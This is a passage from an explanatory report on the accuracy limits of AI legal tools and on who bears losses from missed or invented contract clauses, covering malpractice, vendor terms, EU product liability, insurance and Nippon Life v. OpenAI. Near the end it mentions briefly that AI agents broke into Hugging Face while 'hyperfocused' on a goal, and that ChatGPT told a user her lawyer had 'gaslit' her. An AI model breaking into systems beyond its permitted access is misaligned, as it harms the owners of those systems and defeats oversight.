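The larger concern is that two models may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The results for clinical notes also suggest shared weaknesses, since all eight versions of the model reviewer were poor at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues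 also cite AbsenceBench, a test in which models were good at finding added text but much worse at finding deletions, even when given both the original and the edited document.

A second model can be much less useful for checking a contract review if it makes the same errors as the first. Suppose a model misses ten clauses in 500 contracts, and a second model also misses 2% of such clauses. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the second has an 82% chance of finding all ten. But if both have trouble with the same unusual wording, the second might miss six of the ten, even though its average error rate is low. A company can measure this by running both models on contracts whose clauses it already knows and counting how often the second model finds the clauses that the first one missed. That rate matters more here than the second model's overall accuracy.

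Two models can also miss the same information for reasons unrelated to their training. Any other model given the same shortened contracts as the VA's tool would also have missed a clause on page 20. A second check should therefore start from the complete original document.

Changing the model's task helps somewhat with catching omissions. Fox and colleagues had a model list every fact in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. One version detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the correct ones. Under the cost rule, with a 2% error probability and a $50,000 loss, that detection rate would make the check worth about $370, far more than a model call usually costs. But if the check finds nothing, the probability of an omission falls only from 2% to about 1.4%, so a lawyer should investigate any alarm and still look for omissions when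 there is none.

The method suits contracts that must include a known list of terms, such as those required by Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation. It is harder to use for an open legal question, because someone must first list what a complete answer should contain. A model can list every exception in a statute that the lawyer supplies and check each one against the memo, but this won't catch exceptions in a statute that nobody has found.

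### Answers linked to their sources

Many legal tools link each statement to the passage it came from. These links help a lawyer spot an invented quotation or a misdescribed case more quickly but, like ordinary citations, they do not show which passages the tool missed.

Highlighting passages within the original document may be safer. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) tested 206 law students analyzing legal complaints, some with AI-generated summaries and some with AI-generated highlighting. Highlighting cut the time they needed by about 30% without lowering the measured quality of their work, while summaries alone made no measurable difference. With highlighting, readers still have the whole complaint in front of them and can notice an important sentence that the model left unmarked. The experiment did not test how often they do, and a hurried reader may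 look only at the highlighted passages.

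## Who pays for a missed or invented clause

Suppose a company buys a manufacturer for $40 million. The buyer's law firm runs a vendor's model on the manufacturer's 500 contracts to find terms that could cause trouble after the sale. The contract with the largest customer has a change-of-control clause, which lets the customer leave if the manufacturer is sold. The model misses the clause, and the partner in charge signs a report saying that no major customer can leave because of the sale. Three months later the customer leaves, and the manufacturer is worth only $35 million.

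No court appears to have decided a case like this as of early December 2026. Who bears the $5 million loss therefore depends on the general law of professional negligence, the contracts that AI companies use and the firm's insurance.

### The lawyer and the firm

Rules 11 and 26(g) don't apply, because the report went to a client and not to a court or an opponent. The partner still has professional duties of competence and supervision, and Marshall Dennehey's *Legal Updates for Lawyers' Professional Liability* (2026) says lawyers remain responsible for work they produce with AI. Breaking a professional rule can lead to discipline but doesn't by itself entitle the client to money. To recover money, the client has to sue for malpractice (professional negligence) and prove duty, breach, causation and loss.

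The firm's duty to the buyer is rarely in dispute, since the buyer was its client. The scope of that duty depends on the engagement letter. If the letter limited the review to contracts worth more than $1 million a year, the firm would have a good defense to a claim about a smaller contract, but not to a claim about the largest customer's contract.

The partner and the firm are both liable for the partner's negligence. In most large American firms, the other partners don't have to pay personally. The buyer would normally sue both the partner and the firm and hope the firm's insurer pays.

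A law firm also has less freedom than a software company to limit its liability. The American Bar Association's Model Rules forbid lawyers to limit their malpractice liability in advance unless the client has independent legal advice about the agreement. California forbids such limits even when the client has that advice.

### How much care is enough

The firm breached its duty if it used less skill and care than a reasonably competent lawyer would in similar work. Missing a clause is not automatically negligent. A court would want to know how the firm tested the tool, what it told the client and which contracts a person read.

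Under the test Judge Learned Hand proposed in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the loss it would probably prevent. The same comparison shows whether a check is worth its cost. In this illustration, 30% of the contracts have a change-of-control clause, the model misses 2% of those clauses, and one customer in five would use the clause to leave.

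| | 20 largest customers | Other 480 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with the clause | 6 | 144 |
| Expected misses | 0.12 | 2.88 |
| Loss if a customer leaves | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Expected loss from misses | $120,000 | $28,800 |
| Cost of reading every contract (two hours each at $300) | $12,000 | $288,000 |

Given these numbers, the firm should have had a lawyer read the 20 largest contracts in full, but could reasonably have relied on the model for the rest, perhaps with a keyword search as well. The missed clause was in the largest contract, so the firm would be hard to defend. Evidence that the model misses fewer clauses than junior lawyers would support using the model, but not leaving that contract unread.

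If the missed clause had been in one of the other 480 contracts, the firm might well have done nothing wrong. The buyer would then bear the loss, because negligence law doesn't compensate a client for every error.

Courts seldom make these calculations openly. They usually hear expert testimony about what competent lawyers do, and practice is changing quickly. The 2026 Legal Industry Report found that 69% of legal professionals use generative AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*).

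### Whether avoiding the model could be negligent

If most lawyers come to use models for contract review, a client might sue a firm for not using one. The usual precedent for such an argument is The T.J. Hooper (1932), in which two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their coal barges off the coast of New Jersey. Radios were not yet universal on tugs, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

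A client could make a similar case against a lawyer who read all 500 contracts and overlooked the clause. Running a model as a second reader costs little, and the client's expert could run one afterwards and show the court that it flags the clause.

That demonstration would not be enough, because a model that flags nearly everything, as one did in ContractEval, would flag this clause too. The expert would also have to show that the model flagged few enough clauses for a lawyer to review them all. The 69% figure is also weak evidence of a custom in contract review, because it includes lawyers who use a chatbot to draft emails. For now, a firm that reads the important contracts carefully is very unlikely to be negligent just because it didn't use a model. This could change if experiments show that lawyers with a model reliably find clauses that lawyers without one miss.

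### What the miss cost

Even if the firm was careless, the buyer has to prove what would have happened if the partner had reported the clause.

| What the buyer would have done | Loss caused by the miss |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the purchase | $5 million |
| Obtained the customer's promise to stay before buying | $5 million |
| Negotiated a price $2 million lower | $2 million |
| Bought anyway at the same price | Nothing |

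In Viner v. Sweet (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a client who blames a lawyer for a bad deal must show that, without the lawyer's negligence, the client would more likely than not have got a better deal or made no deal. If the buyer's emails from before the purchase show that its directors knew the customer was unhappy and still wanted the factory, the claim may fail.

English courts treat the decisions of other people differently. In Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons (1995), also a claim over advice on a takeover, the Court of Appeal required the buyer to prove that it would have tried to renegotiate, but only that there was a substantial chance the seller would have agreed, not that the seller probably would have. If there was a 40% chance that the customer would have promised to stay, an American court would normally award nothing for that lost promise, while an English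 court could award 40% of $5 million, or $2 million. At 60%, the American award would be the full $5 million and the English one $3 million.

### The buyer's own part, and the seller's

Most American states reduce damages if the client was partly at fault. The buyer would probably bear little fault for simply approving the tool, because it hired lawyers for their judgment about such things. But if the firm had warned that the model misses about one clause in fifty and proposed reading the 20 largest contracts, and the buyer had refused to pay the $12,000, a jury might put much of the fault on the buyer. It might also find that the firm had not been negligent. If the jury put 20% of the fault on the buyer, the firm would owe $4 million.

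The buyer may also have a claim against the seller. In purchase agreements, sellers commonly promise that the sale will not let anyone terminate a major contract, except for contracts on a list. If the seller left this contract off the list, it broke the promise, whether or not the buyer's lawyers should have noticed the clause. Such agreements often cap the seller's liability. With a cap of 10% of the price, the seller would pay $4 million, and the buyer could claim only the remaining $1 million from its lawyers. If the seller did list the contract and the lawyers overlooked the entry, the buyer has no claim against the seller but an even stronger claim against its lawyers.

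### What the vendor and the developer promise

A firm that has to pay its client may want to recover the loss from the company that sold it the tool. Harvey's *Platform Agreement* (2026) is an example of a legal AI vendor's contract with its customers. The vendor may have bought access to a model from a developer, on terms such as Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

| | Harvey | Anthropic |
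|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Output "may contain errors and misstatements or may be incomplete" | Factual statements may be "false, incomplete, misleading", and the customer must check them |
| Warranty | The service materially matches its documentation, and Harvey provides it in a professional manner | None that outputs are accurate or complete |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits and "other economic loss" | Indirect losses, including lost profits |
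| Usual cap | 12 months' fees or $250,000, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees |
| Defense against claims by outsiders | Intellectual property claims only | Intellectual property claims only |
| Disputes | Arbitration | Arbitration |

OpenAI likewise makes business customers "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of outputs.

If the firm pays $120,000 a year for a tool on Harvey's terms, it could recover at most $250,000, or 5% of what it owes the buyer. It would first have to show a breach, and a missed clause may not be one when the vendor has warned in the contract that output may be incomplete. The firm would have a better argument if the vendor had promised in its documentation that the tool processes whole contracts and the tool had dropped the last 30 pages of one. It would have trouble relying on a salesperson's claim of 99% accuracy, because the customer states in the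 agreement that it relied on nothing outside the agreement. The cap does not apply to liability that the law bars contracts from limiting, such as liability for gross negligence, but an ordinary miss is unlikely to qualify.

The developer is even better protected. A large vendor may pay the developer millions of dollars a year, which would make the liability cap high, but the vendor can recover only its own losses. If the vendor owes the firm $250,000, its claim against the developer is unlikely to be much larger.

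The buyer has no contract with either company, so their liability caps would not normally bind it. But American courts usually reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. They make an exception for businesses that carelessly supply false information to guide a limited group of people in their transactions. The buyer could argue that a contract-review tool does that. The vendor would answer that it didn't know the buyer existed and had told the firm to check the output.

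Vendors have mostly avoided such arguments so far. Insurance Insider US reported in May 2026, citing the AI insurance agency Testudo, that negligence claims over law firms' use of generative AI were not naming the vendors, because the contracts pass responsibility to the firm. Arbitration is also private, so even if a firm won a claim against its vendor, other firms might learn nothing about how tribunals interpret these terms.

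### The European Union's new product liability rules

A company in the European Union (EU) might hope for help from *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for defective products, expressly including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract, so a cap like Harvey's would have no effect against an injured person. Courts can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

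None of this helps the buyer. The directive compensates only people, not companies, and it covers only death and injury, damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally. The directive's recitals state that purely financial loss does not trigger liability by itself. A dentist who personally bought a colleague's practice and lost money because of a missed clause therefore couldn't claim compensation under it either.

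A company that sells someone else's model under its own name can count as a manufacturer under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that businesses selling AI agents under their own brands would therefore be liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. A law firm that offered clients a rebranded contract tool would be in the same position.

Cases where a wrong answer leads to an injury are harder. Suppose a building manager asks a model for the legal pressure limit of a boiler, the model invents one, and the boiler burns a tenant. The directive treats software as a product, but its recitals exclude information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the previous directive, that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A reader had followed the newspaper's tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours,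 when the columnist had meant minutes. An AI company could argue that a false pressure limit is also just information. The tenant would reply that the software malfunctioned when it generated the number. The directive doesn't clearly settle who is right.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order AI companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal and published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The directive would have made claims easier to prove, but national law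 would still have decided whether claimants could recover purely financial losses.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about reviving such rules. One Green member argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in a house. Product liability law already covers exploding chargers, so a revived directive would matter more for losses like the buyer's.

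### What the firm's insurance covers

Law firms buy professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, for claims like the buyer's. Most of these policies don't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" coverage, and it normally helps the firm because insurers have no obvious reason to treat a model's error differently from a trainee's under a policy that covers negligent legal work. A broker quoted in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* found that the vast majority of firms' policies have no express AI exclusion.

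However, Insurance Insider US reported that brokers had seen some sweeping AI exclusions on lawyers' policies and expected more. The insurer Hamilton began adding AI exclusions to professional policies in 2024. Berkley, another insurer, has an exclusion for any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI. It also applies to failure to notice AI content from someone else, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A firm with this exclusion could lose cover because an outside contract reviewer had used a chatbot without telling anyone.

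In this example, the firm owes $5 million and has a policy with a $10 million limit and a $250,000 deductible.

| The firm's policy | Insurer pays | Firm pays |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention AI | $4.75 million | $250,000 |
| Limits AI claims to $1 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| Excludes AI | Nothing | $5 million |

A small firm may not have $5 million. If it doesn't, the exclusion would leave the buyer with only part of the money even after winning its case.

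Three other exclusions that received much attention in 2026 have little to do with this loss. Verisk, which drafts standard insurance wording, released them for general liability policies. They exclude injury, property damage and harms such as defamation caused by generative AI. Insurance Journal reported in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them, but it was still unknown how many would do so.

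Seven of 13 lawyers' insurers told the broker EPIC that AI-related claims had increased over the past year, according to Snape. In earlier surveys, insurers were concerned about AI but were not seeing claims. Insurers may also face many claims at once if a widely used product has a flaw, a risk that Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan discuss for the law firm Slaughter and May. If the same defect caused 200 law firms to each miss a $5 million clause, the total would be $1 billion.

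### If the clause was invented

Now suppose the model instead invents a clause that commits the largest customer until 2031. The partner repeats it in the report, the buyer pays $5 million more because of it, and the customer soon leaves.

The buyer's case against the firm would be stronger than before. Anyone who opened the contract at the cited clause would have found the error within a minute, so the firm would find it very hard to argue that it had taken reasonable care. The buyer would still have to prove that it relied on the report. If its own sales director had read the contract and knew the truth, the invented clause would not have caused the loss.

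If the buyer's staff had used the tool without a lawyer, the buyer would probably bear the loss, because it would be bound by the vendor's terms, including the warning about errors and the cap on liability. The warning beside New York City's chatbot created a similar problem for business owners who relied on it.

A bank might also have lent money for the purchase after reading the partner's report. Lawyers generally owe non-clients a duty of care only in limited situations, such as when the lawyers have invited them to rely on their work. Banks therefore often ask for a letter saying they may rely on the report. Without one, the bank could struggle to recover its losses from the firm.

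If the partner discovers the error before the sale, nobody has relied on it and there is little to compensate beyond wasted time. Repaying part of the fee, as Deloitte did in Australia, might then be an adequate remedy. After the sale, a partial refund would be inadequate, because the fee might be $60,000 and the loss is $5 million.

### If the model released a privileged document

Suppose instead that the firm is defending the company in a lawsuit, and the model fails to flag a lawyer's email as privileged. The firm sends the email to the opponent. The firm can demand it back, but the opponent may argue that the company waived its privilege when the email was disclosed.

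Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), disclosing a privileged document in a federal proceeding does not waive the privilege if the disclosure was inadvertent and the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. The committee that drafted the rule noted in 2007 that using advanced software to screen for privilege may count as reasonable steps, depending on the circumstances. A firm that never tested its model on privileged documents would have trouble showing that it took reasonable steps.

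Rule 502(d) offers better protection. A judge can order that disclosure in the case does not waive privilege, and the order also applies in other federal and state proceedings. The parties can word the order so that nobody has to prove the review was careful. An agreement between the parties without a court order binds only them. With either an order or an agreement, the opponent's lawyers still know what they have read, so the client may still have suffered a loss.

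J-M Manufacturing, a maker of plastic pipes, sued the law firm McDermott Will & Emery over such a disclosure in June 2011. McDermott had defended it against allegations about the quality of pipes sold to federal and state governments. According to CloudNine's *J-M Manufacturing Tries to Clawback Privileged Documents*, J-M alleged that about 3,900 (1.6%) of the 250,000 records produced under McDermott's supervision were privileged. These documents went to the federal government, which passed them to the whistleblower's lawyers. Exterro's *E-Discovery Malpractice* (2011) reports that the opposing lawyers refused to return them and argued that J-M had waived privilege by producing privileged documents twice.

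The review resembled one that a firm might run with a language model today. Outside companies filtered the documents for any that might be privileged, and temporary lawyers screened them. J-M alleged that these lawyers were negligent and that McDermott's own lawyers did only "limited spot-checking", according to ABA Journal's *Malpractice Suit Targets Quality of BigLaw's Temporary Lawyers*. J-M's amended complaint identified the outside companies, but its claim was against the law firm. The legal news site Above the Law wrote at the time that "the vendor doesn't get sued for malpractice".

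The suit does not appear to have produced a published judgment on whether McDermott was negligent. It may be most useful as an example of how hard such a loss is to prove, since J-M would have had to show how much its position worsened because the opponent had the documents. In another malpractice suit over discovery, the law firms argued that their former client would have had to settle even if they had made no mistakes, according to Logikcull's *False certifications and phantom legal hold underlie Big Law malpractice suit*.

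Law firms sometimes bring claims against discovery vendors. Sullivan & Cromwell sued Electronic Evidence Discovery over "untimely and inaccurate" work and refused to pay bills of more than $700,000. The two sides reached a confidential settlement, as ABA Journal's *Sullivan & Cromwell Settles Suit Against E-Discovery Firm* reported.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In the best-known suit against an AI company over legal errors, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over another person's use of ChatGPT. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon in January 2024, and a year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen it. She allegedly gave ChatGPT the correspondence and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and its answer was that he had. Nippon alleges that she then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings, including one with an invented citation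 (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*).

Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. Its complaint accuses OpenAI of interference with the settlement contract, unlicensed practice of law and abuse of process (Nippon Life, 2026). Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *Nippon Life Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Engaged in Unauthorized Practice of Law*.

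OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with its help. OpenAI says that whether she made proper arguments was "a question of her actions", as quoted in The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*. It also argues that software that predicts words cannot have the knowledge and intent that two of Nippon's claims require. Nippon replies that the relevant intent belongs to OpenAI, which trained the model. Nippon also cites OpenAI's report on the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which described them as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

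The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and the court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December. Kalish notes that Nippon relied on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals rather than a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services, which seems a closer fit.

Even a complete victory for Nippon would do little to help the buyer. Nippon complains that it had to respond to meritless filings, whereas the buyer complains that a professional tool performed badly. The buyer would also find it difficult to argue that the vendor had practiced law without a license, because the buyer used the model through a licensed law firm. A ruling that AI companies are responsible for the legal work their products generate could still encourage claims against vendors, and perhaps lead vendors to rewrite their contracts.

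Lawyers have faced far more consequences than AI companies. Insurance Insider US reports that Testudo has counted 720 US incidents in which an attorney was sanctioned or disciplined over invented AI content, with fines as high as $110,000. Clients can lose much more. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a case in which the court struck a lawyer's faulty filings and entered a default judgment against his client. To recover the loss through a malpractice suit, the client would have to show that it would probably have done better if its lawyer had filed honest papers.

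### Where the loss should fall

The main argument for making the law firm pay is that it can prevent the loss most cheaply. The firm knows which of the 500 contracts is with the largest customer, which the vendor doesn't, and could have had a lawyer read it for $600. If the vendor paid for every miss, the firm would have less reason to pay for that review. The firm also charges for its judgment and normally has insurance. When many firms with different insurers each bear their own losses, a single flaw is also less likely to bankrupt the vendor they all depend on.

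The argument for vendor liability is that the vendor can find out things about its product that the firm can't. It can test the product on thousands of contracts, and it knows which clauses the product tends to miss and when an update makes it worse. A vendor that owes at most $250,000 for a $5 million loss has less reason to spend money on finding such problems or telling customers about them. Liability would raise prices. If one firm in 100 had a $5 million claim each year, the vendor would need another $50,000 a year from each customer to cover it. A large firm could probably afford that, but a three-person firm might give up the tool.

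Shared liability could depend on what caused the error. If the vendor honestly states that its tool misses 2% of change-of-control clauses, and the firm still doesn't read the largest contract, the firm should pay. If the software dropped the last 30 pages without warning, or the vendor published a miss rate it knew was too low, the vendor should pay a substantial share. Both may be at fault, since the firm should have read that contract even if the software was defective. An equal split would cost each $2.5 million. Under terms like Harvey's, the firm would bear at least $4.75 million.

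This seems the fairest of the three approaches, but it is the most expensive to apply, because someone has to establish why the model missed the clause, using records of what text it received and which version ran. Firms can adopt this approach without waiting for a court or legislature. A large customer can ask the vendor for a higher liability cap for losses from undisclosed defects, a warranty that the tool reports any text it did not process, and notice before the model changes.
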